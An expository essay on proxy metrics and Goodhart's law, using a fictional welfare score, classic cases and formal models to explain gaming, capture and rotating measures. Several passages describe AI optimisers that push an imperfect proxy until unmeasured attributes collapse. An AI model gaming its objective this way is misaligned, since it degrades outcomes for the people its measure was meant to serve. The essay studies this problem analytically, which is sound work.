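# When proxy metrics become targets in automated decision systems, and whether replacing them in time helps

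## What it means for a stand-in measure to become a target

A proxy metric is a quantity that an organisation measures because it cannot measure what it actually wants. Schools use test marks as a proxy for learning, and a video platform uses minutes watched as a proxy for enjoyment. Much of the time this works tolerably well. But governments and firms now base decisions on these numbers, often through software that determines who gets a benefit, what a hospital earns or which post appears first. Anyone whose income or audience depends on a number has a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it do not advance the organisation's goal. As those ways spread, the number becomes a worse guide. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

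People often recommend two countermeasures to this problem. One is to replace the measure before people learn to exploit it, though more people have recommended this than have tested it. The other is to separately track a second measure and check whether the two diverge.

Proxies can rarely be avoided. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points out that choosing among competitors requires ranking them on a single scale, and that whoever builds the scale has limited time and money. When journal editors decide whether to accept a paper, for example, they would like to know whether its finding will replicate, but nobody knows yet.

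### A welfare agency and its score

A fictional welfare agency wants to send a monthly grant to poor households. Its applicants mostly earn cash in informal work, so the agency cannot observe their income and instead sends interviewers to record what each household owns. A household gets points for each thing it lacks, such as a fridge, a motorcycle or a cement floor, up to a total of 100, and software pays every household that scores 60 or more. The numbers are also made up, but real programmes work similarly.

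The *goal* is the outcome the policy exists to bring about, here that the money reaches people with low incomes. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the score. The *operator*, here the agency, chooses the proxy and runs the system. The *agents* are the people, organisations or software whose behaviour the proxy scores and who can respond to it, here the households. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same scheme, with "regulator" for operator, and adds the condition that agents must have more than one way of producing the proxy. For example, a family may appear to have no motorcycle because it is poor, or because it has moved its motorcycle to a cousin's house for the afternoon.

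A proxy becomes a *target* when somebody attaches a decision, a reward or an optimiser's objective to it. If the agency used the scores only to draw a poverty map for its planners, a family would gain nothing by scoring higher. Once 60 points bring a grant, every family near 60 has a reason to care about its score. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's emergency departments, similarly distinguishes the measurement of waiting times, which a hospital needs, from a target, which is a constraint that someone outside imposes using that measurement. A six-hour limit is meant to prevent overlong waits, not to make six hours the desired wait for every patient.

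*Gaming* means raising the proxy by actions that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule. Putting off buying a fridge breaks no rule, though hiding the motorcycle probably does, and it leaves the family worse off. It is still gaming, because it raises the score without helping to direct the grant to the poor. John and colleagues put the word in scare quotes because it sounds like an accusation, when an agent who games may just be responding sensibly to incentives.

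*Divergence* is a weakening or reversal of the relation between proxy and goal. In the agency's first year, households with 70 points have much lower incomes than households with 50; a few years later the gap has narrowed. *Capture* is the state in which further gains in the proxy no longer bring gains in the goal. A household with 75 points is then no poorer than one with 65, and steering money up the scale no longer steers it towards the poor. (Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that polices it, is a different thing.)

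After capture, pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal or counterproductive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. The agency would meet the strong form if better-off families were better at gaming the score, because they had more relatives with garages and more friends who knew the scoring rules, so that chasing high scores sent money away from the poor. Short of that, a proxy that has diverged from the goal may still be worth having. John and colleagues stress that the divergence is often only partial, and they chose the name "proxy failure" by analogy with market failure, which does not mean that markets have stopped working altogether.

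To check whether its score still tracks poverty, the agency could ask 500 randomly chosen households each year to keep a spending diary, with no grant depending on the answers. Diaries cost too much to collect from every applicant, but a sample is enough for this check. The diary survey is an *audit measure*, a second, independent measure of the same goal with no reward or decision attached. *Rotation* means replacing a proxy, or part of it, before capture, either on a schedule or at a warning sign. For example, every three years the agency might replace items on its list, such as fridges and motorcycles, with others that families have so far had no reason to hide.

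A case from colonial Hanoi, which John and colleagues retell from a historian's account, has most of these parts. In 1902 French officials who feared plague paid rat catchers for each corpse. Deliveries soared, but the rat population underground seemed unaffected. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials began paying for tails instead and opened the bounty to the general public. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents took up rat farming. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. The officials had replaced their proxy for reasons of hygiene, and the new one was easier to fake because a tail can be cut off a living rat. One anecdote proves little about rotation in general, but it shows that a new proxy is no improvement if agents can game it more easily than the old one.

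### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British monetary economist Charles Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks in the early 1970s began to guide policy by the quantity of money as an intermediate step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reports that Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, found quite a stable relationship in 1970. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management the following year, and Goodhart calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down.

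At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he jokingly offered the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He said it rested on "just some limited empirical observation", and later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that this throwaway line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of serious articles had.

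Goodhart knew that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed any monetary relationship, but he noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. That comparison helps separate the effect of control from the effect of those shocks. It does not separate them fully, because the aggregate with the best record probably owes part of that record to luck, and so has the most room to get worse whether or not anyone targets it.

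Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the subject through the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Dartmouth College published it in December 1976. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." He called these two "pessimistic" laws and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

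American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the share of reported crimes they solve, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Campbell relied on believed that burglars confessed to many they had not committed. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but he argued that when they aim at the scores, the scores lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers.

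Campbell also offered his own comparison, between Chicago's vote counts and its census figures. The city took elaborate precautions against fraud in its elections and very few in its census, yet people trusted the census figures more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

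The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was condensing a statement by Keith Hoskin, who had written the year before that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote "will tend to", while Strathern's wording implies that every measure fails once it becomes a target, with no allowance for partial failure or for how much pressure people put on the measure.

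*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Campbell's 1974 conference did come before Goodhart's in Sydney. The observation is probably as old as quotas. Campbell drew on 1950s studies of Soviet factories and American employment offices, and John and colleagues list a 1940 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton on bureaucrats who pursue the means instead of the end.

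The difference between the two claims matters more than their dates. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes Goodhart as an economist noting that inferences about a system break down when its rules change, and Campbell as a social scientist watching people exploit measurements. Applied to the welfare agency, Goodhart's law predicts that the score will stop identifying poor families. Campbell's law predicts that families will also go without fridges and get into the habit of lying to officials. A new list of possessions might make the score accurate again, but it would not undo these effects on families, and spending diaries used only to test the score's accuracy would not detect them.

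Operators can go wrong too. Goodhart notes that authorities which have set a target want to report success, and may be reluctant to act when they notice manipulation. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a paper on recommender systems, observes that research managers who count publications come to judge quality by the count. This weakens any monitoring that operators do themselves. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered the teaching to the test.

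All this evidence bears on capture. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell tested what happens when an operator replaces a spoiled measure with a fresh one.

### What automation changes

Hanoi's officials needed no computer, and nor did the Texarkana contractors. Automation mainly makes gaming more predictable and quicker to learn.

A human caseworker who sees no fridge in the kitchen but a new car outside can suspect that the family has hidden the fridge. Software that applies one fixed rule to every case can't take the car into account unless cars are on its list, so a trick that works for one family works for every family in the same position. The threshold is also exact. A family needs 60 points to get the grant, so one just below the line can work out how much it has to hide. Scores in the records of a Colombian poverty programme show the effects of such a threshold. Some automated systems also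 give faster feedback. A family that waits a year between interviews learns slowly, whereas someone who posts videos can see within hours what the ranking system rewarded, and try again.

People learn the rule faster when it is published. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, but argues that outsiders who must examine a system without knowing its metrics will understand it badly. An operator who keeps the metrics secret therefore loses some outside scrutiny.

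The largest change is that the agent may be software. Most current AI systems work by raising some numerical objective, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that this makes the old risks of metrics worse. An optimiser tries many ways of raising the number and keeps whatever works, whether or not it serves the number's original purpose. John and colleagues conclude from the machine-learning literature that optimising an imperfect proxy is enough to make it fail, even if nobody intends to cheat.

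Automated systems also tend to learn from data that they have helped to produce. If the welfare agency recalculates its points every year from the latest interviews, people will already have moved their motorcycles out of their yards, and the new weights will be based on answers influenced by the old ones. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) names two fields that model this problem: strategic classification, which studies how people respond to a classifier whose rules they know, and performative prediction, which studies predictions that change the data on which the next model trains. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about schools, where indicators become part of the system they measure once they are built into governance.

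These arguments describe mechanisms and do not show that automated scoring is gamed more overall than caseworkers are. A fixed rule cannot be bribed, and its weights can be changed overnight, whereas new instructions for several thousand caseworkers take months. Automation may therefore make rotation easier as well as more necessary.

### Poor, outdated and spoiled by use

People complain of "bad metrics" in at least three situations that call for different repairs.

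A proxy may be inaccurate from the start. If the agency built its list from a survey of the capital, it will misjudge farmers, whose wealth is in land and animals, even if no family has heard of the score. Similarly, a health programme that uses past costs to measure medical need will underestimate the needs of patients who get too little care. Replacing such a proxy on a schedule doesn't help if the operator builds the next one from the same faulty data.

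A stand-in measure can also stop working because the economy changes. Ten years ago, owning a mobile phone was a sign of a comfortable household. Now nearly everyone has one, and the people without one are mostly very old. Nobody bought a phone to change their score. The agency needs to update its list, but it doesn't have to do so quickly or without warning, and the new items will work until the economy shifts again.

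A measure can also decay through use, when families change what they own, or what they show, because points depend on it. Rotation is meant to address this problem. Updating the items once will not work for long, because the new ones start to decay as soon as families work out what they are. Whether rotation is worth the effort depends on how long that takes and how much each change costs.

Manheim divides failures similarly: measures that never matched the goal, measures that are no longer valid, and systems that encourage cheating, by which he means breaking explicit rules. Cheating in this sense is narrower than gaming, since it excludes the family that put off buying a fridge, who broke no explicit rule.

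The three look alike from inside the system because in each case high scores go to the wrong households. Comparing districts and years helps tell them apart. Phones spread in districts without the grant as well as in those with it. If motorcycles disappear from interviews only where the grant exists, while the number on the roads stays the same, the likely cause is the use of the list to award the grant. A list that was wrong from the beginning will not match the spending diaries even in the first year, before anyone has had time to adapt. An agency that first collects diaries in year five lacks that baseline.

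Rotation has no settled literature under that name. Manheim's remedies include secrecy, randomisation and diversification, but not rotation. He comes closest when he says that secret metrics work better if the operator uses them once and then changes them, as examiners do when they write new questions each year, and that a new data source can delay gaming. Practitioners do replace proxies, but a testing body calls this a new test form, a health insurer a revised payment formula, and a machine-learning team a retrained reward model or a retired benchmark.

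## Theory: why a proxy comes apart from its goal under pressure

Whether a new measure would outlast the old one depends on why the old one failed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two require only selection, meaning that someone picks the cases with high scores. The causal mechanism begins with an action by the operator, and the adversarial one requires agents with their own aims. In practice, several mechanisms often operate together.

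### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism applies to any imperfect proxy. High scores come partly from the goal and partly from luck or measurement error, so an operator who selects high scorers also selects partly for luck and error. A city that closes the ten schools with the worst exam results this year will close some that just had a bad year.

Suppose that the welfare agency's score M equals a household's true need G plus random noise, with all three measured as distances from their averages. If need and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, they contribute equally to variation in the score, so the best estimate of a household's need is half its score. About one household in 400 scores 4 or higher. A household with M = 4 has an expected need of only 2, even though no household has hidden anything.

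Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four and say that no choice of measure avoids it. It is also fairly harmless. A household with M = 6 has an expected need of 3, so the score exaggerates need, but households with higher scores are still needier on average, and an agency that knows the size of the noise can correct the scores. In this example, regression alone never leads to capture.

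The extremal mechanism operates only when selection is strong enough to reach cases unlike those in which the operator first observed the relation between proxy and goal. The relation can fail in these cases because the operator's formula was too simple, though accurate enough in the middle of the range, or because a different process governs the extremes. For example, a health ministry may find that hospitals with shorter stays are better run, and then reward the hospital with the shortest stays, which are short because it sends patients home before they can walk.

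In the causal mechanism, the operator acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, pupils from homes with many books do well at school, but if educated parents are the reason for both the books and the marks, a government won't raise marks by sending books to every family. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler case, in which pupils' scores on two tests correlate. A teacher who trains the class in test-taking generally changes one of the traits behind both scores, and the correlation is likely to drop, though the pupils may be no worse off. When a system is monitored, a falling correlation between a proxy and an audit measure can therefore have a harmless cause.

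The adversarial mechanism requires agents whose aims differ from the operator's and who can affect the score. The operator may have created those aims by paying people based on the metric, as the French did with Hanoi's rat farmers. Or the agents may already have had them, like a factory owner who learns how inspectors choose their visits and makes the factory look like the ones they skip. Agents cause harm through the other three mechanisms, so this category mostly describes who applies the pressure.

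### When some agents game better than others

The household example becomes more worrying when the score also rewards gaming. Let M = G + s·g + noise, where G is need, g is a family's ability to game the score, and s is the stakes. A larger grant raises s, so every family exploits its ability more. Need and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the noise now has a variance of only 0.25. These numbers are invented for illustration.

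| Stakes (s) | Correlation of score with need | Correlation of score with gaming ability | Expected need at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

At s = 2, the score measures gaming ability almost as well as it measured need when nothing depended on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, prove a similar result in a fuller model, where people decide how much to game by weighing the effort against the reward. Their agents differ in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about the second trait and less about the first. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can make the information worse for the existing ones. If a bank began to grant loans based on the welfare agency's score, families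 would have another reason to manage their scores, and the score could become less accurate for the agency.

Gaming is harmful here because some families are better at it than others. If every family were equally good at it, higher stakes would add the same number of points to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The agency could then compensate by raising its threshold.

The harm is greatest when better-off families are the best at gaming the score. Suppose need and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.5. The covariance between score and need is then 1 − 0.5s. It reaches zero at s = 2, the point of capture, and beyond that the score directs money towards the better-off. If the two traits are independent, the covariance stays at 1 however high the stakes go, so the score's correlation with need falls but never reaches zero.

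### Effort follows measurement

The standard account in economics is about work that agents stop doing, whereas the gaming in these examples is something they add to their ordinary behaviour. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out this account in their 1991 multitask model. In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can't observe the work itself, only noisy measures of some of its results. The worker dislikes risk and has limited energy, and effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Under these assumptions, a bonus for a result that the employer can measure draws effort away from results that it can't. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the best contract may be a flat salary, provided that people on a flat salary still do a reasonable amount of work.

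A hypothetical teacher has ten free hours a week to divide between exam drill and class discussion. Pupils learn from each in proportion to the square root of the hours spent on it. On a flat salary, she spends five hours on each, and total learning is √5 + √5, or about 4.5. With a bonus for exam marks, she spends all ten hours on drill. The learning that the exam measures rises by 41 per cent, but total learning falls by 29 per cent, to about 3.2. She might also work longer to earn the bonus, but she would have to drill for twenty hours to bring total learning back to 4.5.

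She has not cheated, and the marks are accurate. The problem depends on the assumption that the two tasks compete for her time. If discussion also raised exam marks enough, the same bonus would give her a reason to continue it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies a similar idea to an optimiser instead of a worker. In its model, people care about several attributes, but the proxy includes only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but a resource constraint stops all of them from rising together. The optimiser raises the proxy as far as it can. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

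One example is a content platform whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

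Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement quality begin at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total of 16. At first there is slack, so an optimiser can raise revenue and quality to 5 each without reducing the other two. This brings the total to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy counts only revenue and quality, so the optimiser keeps trading away diversity and well-being until both are at zero. Revenue and quality are then about 7.1 each, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. Both parts of the proxy are good in themselves, and anyone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

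Their main theorem is stronger, and under two conditions the loss can become arbitrarily large. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unachievable or bad (the mathematical term is "compactness"). Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns to every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the first condition. When both conditions hold, the eventual result is the same whatever method the optimiser uses.

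### When the operator expects gaming

An operator who knows that people will respond to a rule can allow for this in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects Contestant based on his features. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, but each change subtracts an amount from his payoff that both players know. Jury's payoff is the share of decisions that match the truth about Contestant's original features. Acceptance is worth 2 units more to Contestant than rejection, so he changes his features whenever he can get accepted by giving up less than 2. The paper gives the example of a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which predicts success. Because books are cheap, parents would buy many that nobody reads to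 get their children admitted.

For weighted scores like the welfare agency's, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) derives a simple remedy. Each applicant puts all their effort into whichever item yields the most points for that effort, and gaining more than a fixed number of points isn't worthwhile for anyone. If that number is 8, the agency should raise its threshold from 60 to 68. Only families with an honest score of 60 or more can then reach the threshold, so the grants go to the same households that the old threshold would have chosen if nobody gamed. One drawback is that a family with an honest score of 62 now has to game to get its grant. The remedy also requires gaming to be equally hard for everyone, and the example with unequal gaming ability shows what happens when it isn't.

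Hardt and colleagues' results depend on the form of the costs. When the cost of a change depends separately on where somebody starts and where they end up, as with buying books, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For general costs, even approximating that accuracy is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on review spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed cost function was fairly inaccurate. However, the best achievable accuracy can still be low. If every family can afford an attic full of books, no threshold on the number of books will separate the good pupils from the others.

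*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the standard assumption that people know the rule perfectly and respond to it optimally, citing evidence that some work to change their features in the wrong direction. Hardt and colleagues' assumption that accuracy should be scored against the original features matters more for the question of capture. Under that assumption, a child who reads the new books and learns from them counts the same as one who never opens them.

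*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes improvement, which changes a feature that causes the outcome, from gaming, which changes a feature that is only correlated with it. If people can raise a proxy only by doing what the operator wants, making it a target does no harm. The paper also assumes, plausibly, that improvement usually takes more effort than gaming, so agents who can do either will tend to start with gaming.

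### The case against inevitability

Strathern's version of the law allows no exceptions, so it goes further than any of these models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on the discrepancy, the difference between the proxy and the goal, and especially on its tail. A distribution's tail describes how often extreme values occur. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, whereas city size has a thick one. The highest proxy scores can come from a very high value of the goal or from a very large discrepancy, and whichever has the thicker tail will account for most of them.

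The outcome depends on how the goal and the discrepancy between proxy and goal are distributed. If both follow power laws, which have thick tails, and the goal's tail is thicker, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, even though one would expect the proxy to fail at the extreme. With normal distributions, that correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. The bad results come from thick-tailed discrepancies. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, stricter selection first improves results on the goal, then makes them sharply worse, and in the end does no better than picking at random.

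El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for thick-tailed distributions. If a proxy's overall correlation with the goal is 0.9, an operator can safely select no smaller a group than roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 is enough to select the top 14 per cent, but selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995. With normal distributions, their corresponding rule would let an operator with a correlation of 0.99 select one case in about 50 billion. An operator who knows only the correlation therefore knows rather little about how small a group it is safe to select.

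Most of these results assume that the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful for any system that changes the people it serves, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate such a system. A recommender shows content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers underestimate the drift and choose among 100,000 settings by predicted satisfaction. Although predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, the setting with the highest predicted satisfaction delivers an actual satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice.

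Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and add a benign form, in which the correlation among top scorers vanishes while the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. They define the weak form as one where the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and the strong form as one where it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead distinguish the weak and strong forms by whether the correlation among top scorers is near zero or negative.

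In the household example without gaming, the score barely predicts which of the very highest scorers are needier, but as a group they are needier than households with lower scores. An agency that monitored only the correlation among its top scorers would raise a false alarm.

For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection keeps improving the goal as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, even if the two are negatively correlated. This explains the turning point in the gaming example. At s = 2 the discrepancy has a variance of 4.25 and the goal a variance of 1, so a correlation of −0.5 between need and gaming ability can cancel the signal completely. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a thick-tailed case in which large discrepancies go with low values of the goal. In that case selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy's tail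 is somewhat thinner, so a thicker tail is not always worse.

This is hard to apply because nobody can observe the tail of the discrepancy without measuring the goal. Capping the score may not prevent a thick tail, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that one can come from the goal rather than the score. This would happen if the welfare agency gave 75 points to a family with a fortune in a foreign bank.

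The philosopher Sven Neth criticises the omitted-attribute theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He accepts that attributes missing from the proxy end up at their minimum, but doubts that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have found the right conditions for this to be harmful. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty but can measure only happiness. Resources allow at most about 3.3 units of each together, or 4.25 units of one with none of the other. Maximising happiness alone therefore produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A society that began with 3 units of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while one that began with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one society is harmed and the other benefits. Neth adds that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lower limit, though a proxy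 can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. The condition holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its lowest possible level, and every achievable state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present. If so, maximising the proxy without limit must eventually leave things worse than they were. A university department that counts publications meets the condition if no number of papers could make up for all of them being trivial. The proof is easy because the condition comes close to stating the conclusion. The condition is still useful, because an operator can ask whether a particular programme's best possible score would be worth having if something unmeasured became as bad as it could be. Neth thinks the answer will often be no. Although he criticises the theorem,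 he does not defend maximising proxies. He regards their failure as a robust problem and is sceptical of the usual cures.

In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions. The angle between them determines how much the goal gains from effort aimed purely at the proxy. At 60 degrees, each unit of effort produces half a unit of the goal. At 90 degrees it produces nothing, and at wider angles it does harm. In his simulations of people competing on the proxy, corruption settles at a stable level that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how much people care about doing their jobs well. Competition also makes people work harder and helps identify the talented, so a target at 60 degrees to the goal might be better than no target if people would otherwise do very little.

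### Where to expect capture

In these models, the clearest warning sign is that people can fake a proxy more easily than they can improve what it stands for, especially if those best at faking it are people the policy isn't meant to help. The welfare score has this weakness because it counts motorcycles, which households can move elsewhere. Thick tails matter less for this score if the agency pays roughly a third of all households, because the outcome then depends little on the most extreme scores.

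A video platform is different. It selects very strongly, picking a few dozen clips out of millions for each viewer, and its proxy omits much of what viewers value. Its software also keeps optimising for as long as it runs. Capture could therefore happen even if every uploader were honest. A school exam with new questions every year is probably safer than either, because the easiest way for most pupils to get higher marks is to study the syllabus, although teachers will still spend less time on whatever the exam leaves out.

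None of these models can be used to predict when a proxy will be captured. Neth points out that inferring the speed requires further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds, and the stakes in the gaming example have no unit that an agency could look up. The theory can help an operator judge which items on a list are most at risk, but not whether to replace them every year or every ten years.

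## Theory: replacing, hiding or randomising the proxy

In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, who studied organisations, argued that performance measures "run down", meaning that they gradually lose the power to distinguish good performers from bad ones. If so, an operator who wants to keep ranking schools or hospitals needs to replace old measures with new ones regularly.

### Measures that run down

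*The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) summarises four processes that Meyer and Gupta blamed for performance measures no longer distinguishing good performers from weak ones. People may become so good at a task that almost everyone scores well. They may learn what the measure covers and neglect everything else. The organisation may replace its weak performers, so that those who remain perform similarly. Or it may ignore differences in performance.

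Gaming here means neglecting unmeasured work, and a measure can become less informative without it. Suppose a hospital's score equals its quality plus noise, and the noise has half the standard deviation of quality. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89. If the weaker hospitals improve until the standard deviation of quality is a quarter of what it was, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though no hospital has got worse. The fall was almost exactly the same at the highest stakes in the earlier example of families gaming a welfare score.

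Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, looks at how the spread of results changes for very different measures, including batting averages in American baseball, the length of hospital stays, emergency shutdowns at the ten best and ten worst nuclear plants, and money-market fund yields. In the chapter *The running down of performance measures*, he argues that when people improve what an organisation measures, the differences between them usually shrink, whether or not they have improved the underlying performance. For a firm, that performance is future cash flow, which nobody can measure yet, so managers find it hard to tell real improvement from improvement in the measure alone. He advises organisations to examine measures continuously and replenish them as they deteriorate.

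A new measure does not always have to replace the old one. If every nuclear plant has very few emergency shutdowns, a regulator can no longer use shutdowns to rank the plants, but a sudden rise at one of them would still be a useful warning sign.

Two of van Thiel and Leeuw's examples call for different repairs. The share of crimes that Dutch police solved was falling, even though more offenders were being arrested, prosecuted and punished. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave serious and minor crimes the same weight. The police were also catching more groups who had committed a single crime together, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. The researchers who studied the case blamed the indicator rather than the police and concluded that the authorities should replace it. In Britain's National Health Service, no patient was supposed to wait more than two years for an operation,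 but the wait was counted only from the first hospital consultation. Hospitals postponed consultations, so recorded waits fell while patients waited as long as ever. Counting from the family doctor's referral would have included this delay without the need for a new measure.

Meyer and Gupta also noticed that organisations keep adding measures, and that the new ones tend to correlate only weakly with the old ones. A weak correlation is expected if the old measure no longer distinguishes good performance from bad, but it may also mean that the new measure tracks something else. Two measures that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the same goal must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. If the old and new measures have a correlation of only 0.2, at least one of them must have a correlation below 0.9 with the goal, but we can't tell which from that figure alone.

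Meyer and Gupta recommended several uncorrelated measures that vary over time but remain comparable. It is hard to achieve both, since a school system that changes its measure every year can't easily tell whether its schools have improved. Van Thiel and Leeuw agree that using a few fixed indicators makes trouble more likely, but they warn that using too many causes trouble too. They give examples of measures going wrong but none of replacements that worked, and they end by asking academics to formulate and test theories.

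### The proxy treadmill

Each replacement gives people something new to exploit. John and colleagues call the resulting arms race the "proxy treadmill", a term from McCoy and Haig's work on pregnancy. In early primate pregnancy, the mother's body originally responded to a particular hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of this hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Both sides then seem to have adapted to each other over several rounds. Embryos now produce enormous amounts of the mimic, mothers' bodies require those amounts, and mutations have made the molecule last longer in the blood.

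John and colleagues distinguish escalation, in which the operator demands more of the same proxy, from elaboration, in which the operator modifies the proxy or adds another. Both happen in universities, where publication counts rise and committees then add newer metrics. The welfare agency would escalate by raising its threshold from 60 to 68 points, and elaborate by adding televisions to its list. Rotation is closer to elaboration, but it also removes old items, so the list doesn't grow with every round.

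An operator may also keep a proxy that has become unreliable because replacing it before competitors do would put the operator at a disadvantage. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. Universities and exam boards face this problem because they have competitors, but welfare agencies do not.

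Regulation can still help despite the treadmill. John and colleagues cite an account of how drug companies and their regulators spent the twentieth century outmanoeuvring each other. Companies often got around the rules, yet medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

Not every proxy leads to a treadmill. The commentary *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (2024) sorts biological models by their assumptions about Goodhart's law to explain why some predict a treadmill and others predict signals that stay reliable. John and colleagues mention two kinds of signal that may last. An index signal is causally tied to the goal, so agents may be unable to raise it without also improving on the goal. A costly signal may inflate but stay informative, because it is less of a burden for the agents whom the operator wants to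 find. For example, the welfare agency could require applicants to queue for a morning. If better-off people lose more in wages by queueing, many of them will stay away, and they will have no trick to learn. But poor families lose the morning too. An operator who has such a proxy has much less reason to rotate.

### How long to keep a proxy

None of these works says how often an operator should replace a proxy, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on. The model and its numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose that a fresh list of possessions is worth v a year to the welfare agency, because it directs money to poorer families. As families learn the list, its worth decays at rate λ, so that after t years it is worth v·e^(−λt) a year. Each replacement costs c, which includes design, testing and new interviews. If the agency replaces the list every T years, its average gain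 per year is

A(T) = [(v/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − c] / T.

This average is highest when

c = (v/λ)[1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT)].

The second equation is equivalent to v·e^(−λT) = A(T), which means the agency should replace its list when the list's current value has fallen to the long-run average. Until then the list returns more than the average, and afterwards it returns less.

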